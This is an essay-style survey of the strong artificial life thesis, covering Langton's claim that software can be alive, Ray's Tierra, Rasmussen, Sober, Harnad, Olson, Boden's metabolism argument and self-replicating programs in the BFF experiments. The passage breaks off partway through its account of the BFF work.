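# The strong artificial life thesis and the moral status of digital beings

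## Langton's claim that software can be alive, 1986–1992

The strong artificial life thesis is the claim that a suitably programmed computer can contain things that are literally alive, not just models of living things. The American computer scientist Christopher Langton set it out in a few papers in the second half of the 1980s. In September 1987 he also organised the first workshop on artificial life, at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, where about 160 computer scientists, biologists, physicists and others compared simulated plants, simulated flocks and programs that copied themselves. Langton hoped that some of these, or their successors, would be organisms in the same sense as a bacterium or an oak, although biologists can use them purely as models.

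If Langton was right, switching off a computer could mean killing something. He raised this himself in his report on the workshop in the spring 1988 issue of the magazine *Whole Earth Review*. He asked how people could justify creating life inside a computer and then ending it by halting the program, and why only living processes made of one particular kind of material should have a right to exist. These are questions about moral status, which a being has if its interests count morally for its own sake. In asking them this way, Langton assumed that being alive is what would matter. That assumption and the claim that software can be alive could each be true without the other.

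### Strong and weak artificial life

Weak artificial life is the claim that computer models can teach people about life, including kinds of life that have never existed, without being alive themselves. Strong artificial life is the claim that some software entities could be literally alive. The labels echo the philosopher John Searle's 1980 distinction between weak AI, the view that a computer is a useful tool for studying the mind, and strong AI, the view that a computer running the right program literally has a mind. Searle drew the distinction to attack strong AI. Langton (1986) was more sympathetic, and in *Studying Artificial Life with Cellular Automata* he compared the relation between artificial and real life to the relation between artificial and real intelligence.

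Authors use "strong" differently. In *The Ontological Basis of Strong Artificial Life*, the philosopher Olson (1997) includes chemical creatures in a test tube and mechanical automata, and uses a separate term, "Computer-Generated Life", for the claim that programming alone can produce an organism. Margaret Boden, another philosopher, reserves "strong" for virtual creatures. The difference matters because the controversy over Langton's thesis is about programs. A laboratory-made cell would have a body and a chemistry, so someone could accept that it is alive without conceding that a program could be.

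The thesis rests on functionalism, the view that what makes something a mind or a living thing is how its parts are organised and what they do, not what they are made of. Functionalism allows for multiple realizability, the possibility that one kind of state or process exists in physically different materials. *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* (Rennard, 2004) gives the everyday example of means of transport, which include cars, planes and roller skates. A functionalist about life thinks "organism" is a word like "vehicle", while an opponent may think it is more like "gold", which refers to a particular material.

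### Langton's argument

Langton's stated aim in 1986 was to build models so lifelike that they "cease to be models of life and become examples of life themselves". The argument that this is possible starts from the observation that biologists have, in effect, a single example of life, because all known organisms share a common descent and one basic chemistry. From one example, nobody can tell which features are essential to life and which are accidents of Earth's history. Alien organisms are unlikely to be available for study soon, so the only option, Langton wrote in *Artificial Life* (a later revision of a 1989 essay), is to make alternatives.

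This is a reason to want other kinds of life, but to argue that a computer could supply them, Langton needed a claim about what life is. In 1988 he argued that no molecule in a cell is alive and that the cell's vitality comes from the relations among its molecules. If the molecules were replaced with other things in similar functional relations, the result should have a similar vitality. The 1989 essay is more guarded. In passages that Rocha (2026) reproduces with page numbers in *The logical mechanisms of life*, Langton calls it the field's main *assumption* that an organism's "logical form" can be separated from its material, and that being alive is a property of the form.

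This does seem to be an assumption. No single molecule is alive, and the same molecules in disorder make a corpse, so organisation is necessary for life. But that doesn't show that the same organisation would be enough whatever the parts were. The complaint that biology has only one example of life also applies to Langton's claim, since one example can't show whether carbon chemistry is essential or incidental.

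A result about reproduction gave the assumption some support. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked what logical organisation would suffice for a machine to reproduce itself. He first imagined a machine floating on a pond among loose machine parts. Given a description of any machine, it finds the parts and builds that machine, so given a description of itself it builds another of its own kind. But the offspring has no description to work from, so it cannot reproduce in turn. Von Neumann therefore added a copier. After building the offspring, the parent duplicates the description and attaches the copy to it. The parent thus uses the description in two ways, interpreting it as instructions and copying it as passive data. Biologists later found that cells use DNA in the same two ways, interpreting it to make proteins and copying it during replication.

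Von Neumann still found the pond and its parts too material, because he wanted to study only the logic of self-reproduction. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam suggested using what is now called a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that are each in one of a fixed number of states. All the cells change at once by the same rule, which depends only on a cell's own state and those of its neighbours. Von Neumann's machine became a pattern in a grid with 29 possible states per cell, and it could still reproduce. Langton (1984), in *Self-Reproduction in Cellular Automata*, presented a much simpler self-reproducing pattern, a loop with its own description circulating around it, and concluded that a machine need not be able to build every other machine in order to reproduce itself.

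Von Neumann wrote that taking the parts as given throws half of the problem out of the window, "and it may be the more important half". The discarded half is how the parts arise from real particles and molecules. Langton replied that this loses the interesting part for someone asking how life on Earth comes out of chemistry, but keeps it for someone asking how lifelike behaviour comes out of simple interacting units. His reply is a fair defence of a science of lifelike behaviour, but to support the claim that the result would be *alive*, it needs the extra premise that being alive requires nothing from the discarded half.

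Reproduction is also only one of the things that cells do. Langton's 1986 paper lists the roles of proteins and nucleic acids: they speed up reactions, carry materials, form structures, regulate production, defend against intruders, and store and transmit information. He proposed that patterns moving through a cellular automaton could serve as artificial molecules, filling these roles without imitating the biomolecules themselves. Because some of these patterns are equivalent to Turing machines, idealised computers that can carry out any computation, he inferred that they could fill many of the roles and that artificial life was a "distinct possibility". He thought a self-reproducing machine on its own might still not count as alive, but a colony of cooperating machines with shared reproductive machinery seemed to him much more like a living cell. He mentioned energy storage only briefly,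 assigning it to fats and complex sugars, and later critics would raise their strongest objections over metabolism.

The 1989 essay, which opened the proceedings of the Los Alamos workshop, is bolder. Langton says that "artificial" describes the parts, not the processes that emerge from them. He argues that if programmers get the parts right, the processes will be as genuine as natural ones, and artificial life "will therefore be genuine life" made of different stuff. His example is Boids, a program by Craig Reynolds in which simulated birds avoid obstacles and stay near their neighbours without bumping into them. Langton grants that boids are nothing like birds, but says that what they do and what birds do are both instances of flocking.

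Flocking is a good example, but perhaps too favourable to Langton's claim. It is a pattern of positions and movements, and it is easy to accept that very different things can share such a pattern. A doubter would ask whether being alive is also a pattern of this kind. About a decade after the essay, Langton conceded part of this objection in *A New Definition of Artificial Life*. An artefact that grows, reproduces and responds to its surroundings need not be alive, just as a black thing need not be a raven even though all ravens are black. He still expected that machines which reproduce, evolve and acquire purposes of their own would qualify as alive.

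Langton attached two qualifications to his thesis that his critics sometimes overlook. In 1989 he wrote that computers themselves will not be alive, but will support "informational universes" in which populations of informational molecules interact. In the revised essay he also warned against describing life as "a computation". If people bring life to computers, he argued, it will be because computers have properties that allow someone to organise them so that the computers themselves become alive. This is hard to reconcile with his statement, repeated in the revised essay, that computers themselves will not be alive. It leaves unclear whether the organism is supposed to be the hardware, a process in it, or the information.

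By 1992 Langton had another argument, which Olson quotes. He argued that any definition broad enough to include all known biological life will also include certain computer processes, so consistency requires people to call those processes alive. This works if life is defined only by functions such as reproduction, adaptation and response to stimuli. But a definition that also requires a physical body or an exchange of materials with the surroundings could cover every known organism and still exclude software. Langton would have to show that such a requirement is arbitrary.

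### Tierra

Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, presented a working program as an example of living software. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) said he aimed to synthesise life rather than simulate it, and counted a system as living if it replicates itself and is capable of open-ended evolution. In his view, computer viruses fail this test because they copy themselves but probably cannot evolve. Most computer models of evolution also fail, because the simulator does the copying and applies a standard of fitness that the programmer chose in advance.

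Ray's system, Tierra (Spanish for "Earth"), is a virtual computer that runs as software on a real one. Ray used a virtual computer because self-copying programs that evolved in real machine code might spread like viruses, and because almost any random change to real machine code breaks the program. He therefore designed a language with only 32 instructions. Its programs refer to places in memory by matching short patterns instead of using numerical addresses, roughly as molecules in a cell find one another by shape.

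A run begins with one hand-written program, the 80-instruction "ancestor", in a memory called the "soup", which has room for 60,000 instructions. The ancestor locates the patterns that mark its beginning and end, calculates its length from their positions, requests a free block of memory of that size, and copies itself into the block one instruction at a time. A "divide" instruction then gives the copy its own virtual processor, and the copy starts the same cycle. The first replication takes 839 steps.

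In Ray's analogy, memory corresponds to space and processor time to energy. The operating system gives each program in turn a small slice of processor time. After about 400,000 executed instructions, memory contains some 375 programs and is 80 per cent full, and from then on a routine called the reaper removes programs to make room. It takes the program at the head of a queue, which is usually old, though programs that commit errors move towards the head faster. Bits also flip at random, about one for every 10,000 instructions executed and one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Programs that leave more copies become more common without anyone grading them.

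Tierra's most striking product was a parasite 45 instructions long, which can arise from a single flipped bit. Instruction 42 of the ancestor program is part of the pattern 1100, which marks the start of the copying routine. One flip changes the pattern to 1110, which marks the end of the program. The mutant therefore measures its own length as 45 instructions and copies only those, so its offspring lacks the copying routine and cannot reproduce alone. But Tierra protects a program's memory only against overwriting, so any program may read and execute another's code. If an intact program lies within range, generally 200 to 400 instructions away, the parasite reproduces by running that program's copying routine. The host loses nothing directly, but it now has a competitor that reproduces quickly.

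Some programs of 79 instructions were resistant to parasites. A parasite that Ray placed between two of them soon died out, whereas parasites and ancestors together went through a stable cycle and coexisted indefinitely. A parasite of 51 instructions then overcame the resistance. There were also hyper-parasites, which drove the parasites to extinction. When a parasite called a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine reset the parasite's processor, which from then on copied the hyper-parasite. The hyper-parasites' descendants included "social" programs, which could replicate only in groups, and cheats later invaded these groups. According to the University of Delaware's Messenger, the smallest program to appear had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor. Ray told the magazine that he had not foreseen such variety.

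Tierra is strong evidence that natural selection can operate inside a computer. The programs vary, pass on their variations and differ in how many copies they leave, and Ray did not write the parasites. Whether Tierra is also evidence that the programs are *alive* depends on his definition of life, and he admitted that general agreement on any such definition was unlikely. Someone who thinks that life takes more than copying and evolving can accept every result in the paper. When Ray explained why the system was safe, he wrote that its programs would be "nothing more than data on a real computer". He meant that they could not escape, but a sceptic could use the same words to deny that they are alive. The literary scholar Katherine Hayles observed that Ray talked about the programs as natural forms of life and treated only their medium as artificial. She looked for the source of that conviction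 in the stories and metaphors around the programs as well as in their scientific content.

### Rasmussen's argument

Steen Rasmussen, a Danish physicist who had run similar experiments with soups of machine instructions, tried to reach the conclusion by general reasoning. He presented the argument at the second artificial life workshop and published it in 1992. In Rennard's summary it runs as follows:

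1. A universal computer can simulate any physical process.
2. Life is a physical process.
3. Criteria exist by which people can tell living things from non-living ones.
4. An artificial organism must perceive a reality of its own, which is as real to it as ours is to us.
5. The two realities have the same ontological status, so neither is more real than the other.
6. By studying artificial realities people can learn about reality in general, including their own.

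The first three premises are supposed to show that life in a computer is possible. The first, a version of the physical Church–Turing thesis, is open to some doubt. Rennard notes that nobody has proved digital computers equivalent to analogue ones, and that certain analogue devices could in theory outdo any Turing machine, although it seems impossible to build them. The second premise is the least controversial. The third is less secure than it looks, given Langton's own point about the single example. Rasmussen also grants, in a later Danish article, *Aspekter af liv, information, virkelighed og fysik*, that there is no general agreement on what life is.

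Even if all three premises are true, they show only that a computer can *simulate* life and that there are criteria for being alive. The argument needs another premise to show that something in the computer meets those criteria, rather than representing something that would. Critics soon replied that simulating a thing is not being that thing. The wording of the argument can hide this gap. For example, Rennard quotes a statement of the Church–Turing thesis which says that any physical process can be "re-created" in a computational medium, which is already a stronger claim than that it can be simulated.

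The fifth premise, that a simulated world is as real as ours, would imply that an organism in it is as much an organism as any other. But anyone who doubts that simulated organisms are organisms will doubt this premise for the same reason. The fourth premise presupposes an artificial organism that perceives.

This objection has less force against Langton's version, since he never proposed to simulate biomolecules and call the simulation alive. He wanted other things that perform the same functions. Ray's programs do so in at least one respect, because when the copying routine finishes, the computer's memory contains an actual second copy. A defender of strong artificial life would have to show that the rest of what an organism does can also literally happen inside a computer.

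## Whether a simulated organism is an organism, 1991–1997

Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, discussed strong artificial life in the same volume of proceedings that carried Rasmussen's argument. His essay, *Learning from functionalism*, begins by separating two roles that computers might play in biology. Mark Bedau and Carol Cleland reprinted it in their 2010 anthology *The Nature of Life*. In the first role, the computer is a calculating aid, which Sober compares to pencil and paper or a slide rule. Biologists often have mathematical models that they cannot solve, so they choose starting values, have the computer apply the model's rules repeatedly, and examine the results. The models are about life, but nobody needs to regard the computer as alive, just as an engineer who calculates how a bridge will behave under stress doesn't need to regard the computer as a bridge.

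Population geneticists had worked this way since the 1960s, and Sober did not object. He thought that many artificial life researchers were doing the same thing, and that their work would be less interesting if the outcome was obvious beforehand or the model was very unrealistic. This use of computers is weak artificial life. The strong thesis claims that something in the computer is itself an instance of life, and a model's success as a research tool is no evidence for that.

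Functionalism alone doesn't establish that a simulated organism is an organism. Bridges are multiply realizable, since people build them from stone, steel and rope, but all of these carry something across a gap, and a calculation about a bridge doesn't. Similarly, someone can accept that life could exist in many materials, including silicon, and deny that a program about organisms does what organisms do. This may explain why two readers described Sober's essay so differently, and both could be right. The philosopher Brian Keeley, whose notes are reproduced in Libarynth's *A Philosophy of Artificial Life Bibliography*, called it a discussion and defence of a functionalist approach to artificial life. In *Lively fights of fancy* (1997), a review of an anthology that included the essay, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad wrote that Sober's essay gives a negative answer on whether virtual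 creatures would come alive.

Langton had relied on a parallel between life and the mind, which Bedau set out more fully in *Philosophical Aspects of Artificial Life* (1992). Functionalists hold that what matters about a mind is how its internal states interact with one another and with inputs and outputs. Bedau found the same approach to life attractive.

But functionalism about the mind, even if true, supports the strong thesis less than Langton needed, because life and mind differ in their inputs and outputs. A computer can really take in and give out many of a mind's inputs and outputs, such as questions and answers, whereas an organism takes in food and gives out waste. A functionalist who counts such exchanges of material among the functions of life can hold that a robot or a silicon-based creature might be alive while a program could not.

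### Virtual fire and synthetic life

Harnad (1994), in *Levels of Functional Equivalence in Reverse Bioengineering*, distinguished virtual life, which is a computation, from synthetic life, which is a physical system that people or machines have built. He saw no reason to doubt that a synthetic system could be alive. His case against virtual life was that a computer manipulates symbols by rules based only on the symbols' shapes, which are arbitrary. People can interpret the symbols as numbers, chess positions or organisms, but on Harnad's account the meaning is in people's heads. He compared the symbols to a Chinese–Chinese dictionary used by someone who knows no Chinese, who could go from entry to entry forever without reaching a meaning.

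A simulated forest fire consists of symbols that people can interpret as burning trees, and it isn't hot. Equipment that let a visitor see, smell and feel the fire would not change this, because the fire still could not spread to real woods. Harnad argues that a simulated organism likewise consists of symbols that people can interpret as a living thing, and it isn't alive. He thinks people are more easily misled about life than about fire because they can observe burning but can't directly observe being alive, just as they can't directly observe having a mind. He doubts that life has any hidden essence, and suspects that people who see life in a program are imagining that it has a mind.

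Harnad proposed a rough test for synthetic life. If creatures built by people could eat natural species, be eaten by them, and survive and reproduce among them for generations, natural selection would act on them as it does on any other organism. It would then be arbitrary to deny that they were alive. Harnad was unsure how closely such creatures would have to resemble natural ones inside. Surviving in the biosphere might require the same molecules, although he bet that it wouldn't. He did not offer the test as a necessary condition for life, and it would be a poor one, since alien microbes that could not digest anything on Earth would fail it and still be alive.

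At a robotics meeting in Flanders, Langton asked Harnad to suppose that someone encoded the whole state of the early Earth in a computer, and that the simulation went on to evolve cells, mammals and finally the two of them having that same conversation. Harnad accepted that this was possible in principle. Langton then asked what could be missing, since the simulation could also include any difference Harnad named. Harnad answered that it would still be like an extremely accurate book, which is about organisms only because readers interpret it that way, whereas the real biosphere is what it is whether or not anyone interprets it.

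Harnad answers the challenge in Flanders well, since adding a simulation of wetness won't help if the simulated ocean isn't wet. That challenge depended on simulating biochemistry, though Langton's published argument did not. Harnad's answer also assumes that life is like heat, but some simulations do produce what they simulate. Bedau grants that a simulated hurricane is not a hurricane, but observes that a good simulation of jazz improvisation seems to produce real jazz, and a theorem-proving program seems to produce real proofs.

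He also sees no obvious counterpart to Searle's Chinese room in the case of life. In that thought experiment, which Harnad drew on, a man answers letters in Chinese by following a program's rules, without understanding a word. The example appeals to what the man does or does not experience, but an organism need not experience anything.

Keeley's 1994 paper, partly an answer to Sober and Harnad, discusses "blip world", a program modelled on Tierra. In a passage that Olson quotes, Keeley argues that any biological behaviour in blip world is due to its physical properties and not its computational ones, because a computer is "a very down-to-earth physical system, a machine". If so, a running program is more than a set of symbols that need interpreting. Harnad could accept that much. He granted that a computer running a simulated fire is part of the real world, but called it the wrong part. The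 currents in its circuits are real, but they don't set anything alight. Keeley's reply works only if the circuits carry out some activity of organisms and don't merely represent it.

### Copying in memory

Self-copying is the best candidate for a property of life that digital organisms really have. In *Life, "Artificial Life," and Scientific Explanation*, Marc Lange (1996) describes a digital organism as a machine-language program that, when it runs, is sometimes copied to another place in the computer's memory. One way to tell whether this copying is real is to check whether the description stays true when nobody interprets the symbols.

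When a stored number in an ordinary model of a rabbit population goes from 10 to 11, nothing in the computer has reproduced. The number stands for rabbits only because a biologist decided that it should, and it could equally stand for bank notes. In Tierra, however, an engineer who had never heard of artificial life could inspect the memory before and after a replication, find a certain sequence of 80 instructions once and then twice, and trace the second sequence to the running of the first. Tierra's memory belongs to a virtual computer, but the real computer has to store it, so a copy in one is also a copy in the other. Software does "interpret" the instructions, but in the programmer's sense of carrying them out, which is a physical process that doesn't need a person to supply a meaning.

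Copying and natural selection really occur among the programs in Tierra, so Harnad's comparison with fire fails for these two properties.

The fact that Tierran programs copy themselves does not settle whether they are alive. Ray did not count computer viruses as alive although they copy themselves, and mules are alive although they hardly ever reproduce. Bedau (1998) points out more generally, in *Four Puzzles about Life*, that non-living things can have each of the hallmarks of life. Tierran copying also differs from cell division. A dividing cell has to gather materials and build a second body from them, whereas a Tierran program changes the contents of an existing block of memory. The result is certainly a second copy of a pattern, but whether it is a second organism depends on what sort of thing an organism is.

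### What the organism would be

In his paper, Olson argues that life is a property, so if there is life in a computer, some particular thing must have it. Supporters of the strong artificial life thesis had pointed at images on a screen and spoken of "computer processes" or creatures "in silico", without saying what the creatures were made of or where they were. Olson asks what stops one of them from biting him. He considers every answer he can think of and compares the supposed organisms with an elephant.

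Langton's talk of informational universes suggests that the organism is a pattern of pure information, like a program considered apart from its copies. Olson objects that such a pattern cannot change. Corrupting a copy of a program changes that copy but not the program itself, which is what a programmer can copyright. Organisms, however, come into being, develop and die. Calling the program alive is therefore like calling the species *Elephas maximus* a living thing instead of the individual elephants.

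His second argument starts from the fact that an elephant also embodies many patterns of information, at least as lifelike as any program. If such patterns can be alive, then there is a purely informational elephant besides the five-ton animal. But an informational elephant always comes with a flesh-and-blood one that embodies it, so a living program should also come with a living physical thing inside the computer. Supporters could sensibly reply that they only ever meant the running copy, not the abstract program, but this concedes that the organism is physical.

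Rasmussen's talk of a second reality suggests instead that the organism is a concrete thing in a world of its own, with its own laws of nature and no spatial relation to ours. The theorist Howard Pattee had raised this possibility in 1989 without endorsing it. Olson compares it to the idea that Tolkien, by writing *The Hobbit*, created a planet with real goblins on it. That would make storytellers gods, morally accountable for what their characters suffer. Programs are more detailed than novels. Conan Doyle's stories do not determine what Sherlock Holmes would have done in a case Doyle never wrote about, whereas a program ideally yields a definite result for any starting conditions. But adding detail to a description does not make it true of a real thing, and if anything makes it less likely to be true.

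Comparing a running program to a novel is not quite fair, because the program makes things happen and the novel only describes them. But those things happen in the computer, so they give no reason to believe in a separate world.

A third possibility is that the organism is an electronic process. Few would deny that programming can produce processes, and some of them may be as complex as the simplest organisms. Olson replies that an elephant's metabolism is also a complex process, and surely as lifelike as anything in a computer. If that process is alive in the same sense as the animal, there are two elephants where people thought there was one, and only one of them weighs five tons. Also, an elephant's metabolism can't exist without a material elephant, so a living process in a computer should come with a living piece of hardware. Someone who thinks organisms are processes would count only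 one elephant, the process, and so escape the first objection, but they would have to explain how a process can weigh five tons.

That leaves the hardware, which Olson considers the most defensible reading. Just as a chemical process unites lifeless atoms into a bacterium, a sufficiently complex electronic process might unite some of a computer's metal and silicon into a living thing. The organism would be a spidery object with a definite size and mass, visible to anyone who opened the case. It could move only by taking in more of the hardware or giving some up, which would make it more like a plant than an animal. When the program stopped, it would die and leave "a wiry corpse". Olson calls this hypothesis bold but not obviously absurd. It also avoids Harnad's objection, since a piece of metal and silicon is not a symbol.

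This reading fits Langton's remark that computers might become alive better than his statement that computers themselves will not be alive. It also fits Tierra awkwardly. The programs occupy separate blocks of memory but take turns on the same processor, so it is unclear which parts of the chip belong to which organism. A program moved to another block would run as before in different material. Elephants replace their material too, but gradually, and they take the new material in from outside. It is also unclear what counts as death. An operator can save the contents of memory, switch the machine off and resume the run a year later, which looks more like dormancy than dying. A supporter might answer that electronic life would naturally have odd boundaries and deaths, but would then need to say what makes a region of a chip one organism rather than several, or part of one.

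### Whether "alive" explains anything

Even if everyone agreed about what the programs do and which parts of the machine do it, whether the programs are alive might still seem an open question. Bedau lists Sober among the sceptics who think that the general question of what life is has no interesting answer, and in *What is Life?* he also cites Sober for the view that defining life has no direct bearing on current biological research. If that is right, then once the facts about copying, evolving and using energy were settled, the dispute over the strong thesis would only be about which word to use.

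Lange wrote partly in answer to Sober. He distinguishes life from the "signs of life", such as movement or reproduction, and asks whether the concept of life explains anything in biology that the signs do not. He examines historical episodes in which scientists explained something by saying that it was alive, and tries to show how such explanations could be illuminating even though nobody could define life in other terms. In notes on the paper, Keeley praises it for showing that the word "life" has explanatory value even when its definition is vague.

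One of the works Lange cites illustrates how this could be. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw particles from pollen grains jiggling in water under his microscope. It was reasonable to wonder whether they moved because they were alive. That would have been a real explanation, because it went beyond describing the movement and further observation could count against it. Brown found that particles of lifeless minerals jiggled in the same way, so life was not the cause. If "alive" had only meant moving and showing the other signs of life, he would have had much less to find out.

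Bedau, who also disagrees with Sober, points to the search for life on other planets. He thinks the searchers suspect that the signs of life occur together for a reason, and are not looking merely for things that metabolise and things that reproduce. This suspicion could be mistaken, and their search doesn't show that life is a single thing. But the sceptic has to explain why such different properties occur together so often in nature.

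If Lange and Bedau are right, the strong thesis makes a substantial claim, but one that is harder to support. An observer who learns that a speck in pond water is alive can expect it to feed, grow and eventually die, even if all it has done so far is move. It is hard to find anything similar that an observer would learn from being told that a program in Tierra is alive. A single flipped bit explains how the parasite arose, and that explanation works equally well if the parasite is only data. The signs of life that Tierra does have also don't seem to predict the others. Its ancestor program measures itself, copies itself and divides, but it does not grow. It feeds only in the sense that Ray chose to compare processor time to energy, so its feeding is still an interpretation by the test that showed its copying to be real.

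## Boden's argument from metabolism and the replies, 1999–2026

Boden (1999), in *Is Metabolism Necessary?*, argued that programs cannot be alive because they do not metabolise. She accepted that life has no agreed definition, so in a longer preprint of the paper (1998) she began with the properties people usually mention: self-organisation, emergence, autonomy, growth, development, reproduction, adaptation, responsiveness and metabolism. She provisionally added evolution. She treated self-organisation as the central property and the others as aspects of it. In self-organisation, order arises and persists without anyone imposing it from outside. But this is not enough for life. In the Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction, two liquids form whorls and circles when mixed, and nobody thinks the mixture is alive.

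Boden observed that supporters of strong artificial life can interpret every property on the list except metabolism as abstract. They can treat reproduction as self-copying, and evolution as variation and selection among the copies, whatever the copies are made of. Metabolism seems to tie life to matter and energy, so whether a program could be alive depends on what metabolism is. Boden identified three meanings of the word.

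### Three meanings of metabolism

The weakest meaning of metabolism is dependence on energy. A living thing needs energy to go on existing, and so does a running program, as Langton and Ray pointed out. If metabolism required only this, strong artificial life would be possible, and cutting the power would kill the creatures in the computer. But dependence on energy is a poor mark of life. Boden says that a volcano does not metabolise, although an active volcano could not exist without huge amounts of energy.

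A stronger sense of metabolism adds an individual energy supply. Each creature has or collects a finite amount of energy, uses it for its activities, and dies when it runs out and can get no more. Many programs model this, and some give a creature separate supplies for different drives, so that it may have energy left to mate but not to fight. These supplies are only numbers that represent energy, so requiring a real supply excludes virtual creatures but admits robots that carry batteries.

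Biologists use "metabolism" in a stronger sense, to mean a body's use of matter and energy to build and maintain itself and to stay distinct from its surroundings. Boden argued that this needs a fairly complex chemistry. An organism that took in energy only at the moment of use would be vulnerable to any shortage, so evolution favours organisms that can store it. Storage requires some reactions that convert energy into a storable substance and others that release it again. These reactions will probably produce waste, which the organism has to neutralise or get rid of.

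No virtual creature does any of this, and neither did any robot Boden knew of. By the same standard, a pacemaker is not alive, however closely it works with a living heart. A chemical system made in a laboratory could qualify, and Boden allowed that its chemistry might be exotic, perhaps not even carbon-based. In *Alien life* (2003), she applied the same three meanings to how people would recognise extraterrestrial life.

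### Norns and tortoises

Boden tested her distinctions on *Creatures*, a 1996 computer game with an unusually detailed simulation of body chemistry. Players hatch and raise small animals called norns. A norn starts with a simulated brain of about 1,000 neurons and 5,000 connections, and its genes also set up its metabolism, which uses 255 simulated substances. These combine, decay, change into one another and act as catalysts to model processes and substances such as glucose metabolism, poisons and antibodies. Steve Grand, the game's main designer, regarded norns as primitive forms of life. Some players mourned a norn that died, although they could hatch another at the touch of a button.

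Around 1950 the neurophysiologist Grey Walter had built two much simpler creatures, robots called Elmer and Elsie that he described as tortoises. They moved around the floor on battery power, and every so often they stopped what they were doing to recharge.

Norns and tortoises both need electricity to do anything, but only the tortoises have their own energy supply. A tortoise's battery runs down as it moves, and the tortoise stops if it fails to recharge. When a norn's glucose level falls, the computer has no less electricity than before, and a programmer could restore the level by typing in a number. Neither creature builds or repairs its body. Elmer did not grow his motors, and a norn's glucose cannot become part of anything. The tortoises therefore come closer to metabolising, although the norns have more elaborate chemistry.

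Boden wrote that words like "eat" and "hungry" strictly need quotation marks when applied to norns, but that "learn" does not, because the programs really do change their behaviour as a result of their individual histories. A computer can actually learn, just as it can do the copying in Tierra, but it can only represent the digestion of glucose.

### The simulated cell

Boden compared metabolism in the biologist's sense with autopoiesis, a term the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced in the early 1970s. An autopoietic system continuously produces its own components and its own boundary. The basic example is a cell, whose chemistry makes the membrane that holds the chemistry together. Varela, Maturana and a colleague published a model of the process in 1974, and Milan Zeleny developed it further in 1977.

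Zeleny's model is a cellular automaton with about twenty rules. Its grid contains units of "substrate" and a few "catalysts". When a catalyst meets two units of substrate, the two units combine into a link. Links bond into chains, and a chain that closes on itself forms a membrane around the catalyst. Substrate can pass through the membrane, but catalysts and loose links cannot, so the catalyst stays inside and keeps receiving raw material. Occasionally a link in the membrane disintegrates into substrate, and the chain can bond again across the gap. The membrane therefore forms without a designer placing it there, and it can repair itself.

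Maturana, Varela and Zeleny thought the ring was autopoietic but not alive, because they held that a living thing must be autopoietic in physical space. This restriction may seem odd, since they defined autopoiesis by the relations among processes and not by any particular material. A supporter of strong artificial life could ask why a grid in a computer is the wrong sort of space. Bedau says that the self-organisation in another cellular automaton, John Conway's Game of Life, is a new instance of the phenomenon and not a representation of chemical self-organisation.

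The same may be true of Zeleny's ring, considered as a pattern. But when a link "forms", an existing square of the grid changes its state. The automaton doesn't produce a new component the way a cell produces a molecule. So the model is good evidence that a pattern in a computer can maintain itself, but much weaker evidence that it can produce its own components.

Boden differed from Maturana and Varela on several points, although both accounts rule out living software. Maturana and Varela gave most weight to a boundary that the system makes for itself. A set of reactions in a test tube is not autopoietic, because the glass supplies its boundary. They also held that a living thing is dead once its autopoiesis stops, whereas Boden would count a frozen spore as alive even if its metabolism had stopped completely, provided it could start again. She rejected their claim that every living thing,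 even an amoeba, is a cognitive system.

### Whether metabolism could come off the list

Boden anticipated the objection that metabolism is a feature only of life as we know it, and that the list of criteria for life can change, since she had been willing to add evolution to it. She answered that there are strong, though perhaps not sufficient, scientific reasons to count evolution as a criterion, but no good reason to remove metabolism. She thought the only reason offered was a functionalism that begs the question by assuming that life is abstract. She called this "angels-on-pinheads" functionalism, because squads of angels jumping on and off immaterial pinheads could in principle satisfy Hilary Putnam's original definition of a functional system.

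This is a fair criticism of Langton, who did call the separability of form and material an assumption. But Boden's own argument is open to a similar charge. Few people would deny her claim that metabolism is a necessary feature of self-organising *bodily* creatures, but her opponents dispute that a living thing needs a body of that kind. Showing that metabolism is crucial to every known organism can't settle this, since all known organisms share a common descent.

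A better argument for keeping metabolism on the list is that it would help explain why the signs of life so often occur together. A body that constantly breaks down and rebuilds itself has to take in food, get rid of waste and cope with shortages, and it dies if the rebuilding stops for good. Self-copying doesn't explain why they occur together, because a thing that copies itself may not need to do any of the rest.

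Bedau's rival explanation of life gives a reason to drop metabolism as a requirement for life that doesn't start from functionalism. In a 1996 essay, he proposed that the primary living thing is a system that keeps adapting in new ways as its circumstances change. The main example is a population evolving by natural selection. Individual organisms are alive in a secondary sense, because such a system produces and sustains them. Populations of programs can evolve too, so on this view software could in principle be alive.

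Boden raised several objections to making evolution a criterion of life. A lion or an oak would no longer be a basic example of a living thing, and a population that had stopped evolving would be at best "dormant". Creationism would be self-contradictory rather than merely false. If the criterion instead required each organism to belong to a species that reproduces and has evolved, it would cast doubt on whether mules are alive, and whether an animal was alive would depend on something outside it. Genetic engineers might also one day make an organism that could not vary, and therefore could not evolve, and it would be strange to deny that it was alive.

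Some of these objections have answers. Mules qualify under Bedau's definition, since evolving populations produce them. The objection about creationism is weak, because Bedau can present his definition as a discovery about life, like the discovery that water is H₂O. Creationists would then be wrong without contradicting themselves, as were people who had other theories about water.

A harder case is a bacterium that feeds, grows and divides, but copies its DNA so perfectly that its descendants will never evolve. Most biologists would surely call it alive. Bedau could reply that the bacterium, or whoever made it, descends from organisms that evolved. But an identical bacterium that had come together by chance would seem just as alive. If so, evolution is not necessary for life. This undermines the best reason for replacing metabolism with evolution as a requirement, though it doesn't prove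 that metabolism is necessary.

### Self-copying programs from random code

Ray wrote the first program in Tierra by hand, so Tierra could show how digital organisms evolve but not how they might begin. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, most of them at Google, looked for self-copying programs that nobody had written. They extended Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal programming language, so that programs could overwrite themselves and each other, and named the resulting family of languages BFF.

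The soup in the main experiment holds 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, and the computer skips the rest. In each round, or epoch, the computer picks random pairs of programs, joins each pair into one string of 128 bytes, runs it, cuts it in half and returns the halves to the soup. The system itself never copies or scores a program.

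In some runs, a program eventually appears that copies itself over whatever the computer joins to it, and its copies fill the soup. To detect this, the team compared how varied the individual bytes were with how far a standard compression program could shrink the whole soup. Random noise hardly shrinks, whereas a soup full of copies of one string shrinks a great deal, even if its bytes are just as varied.

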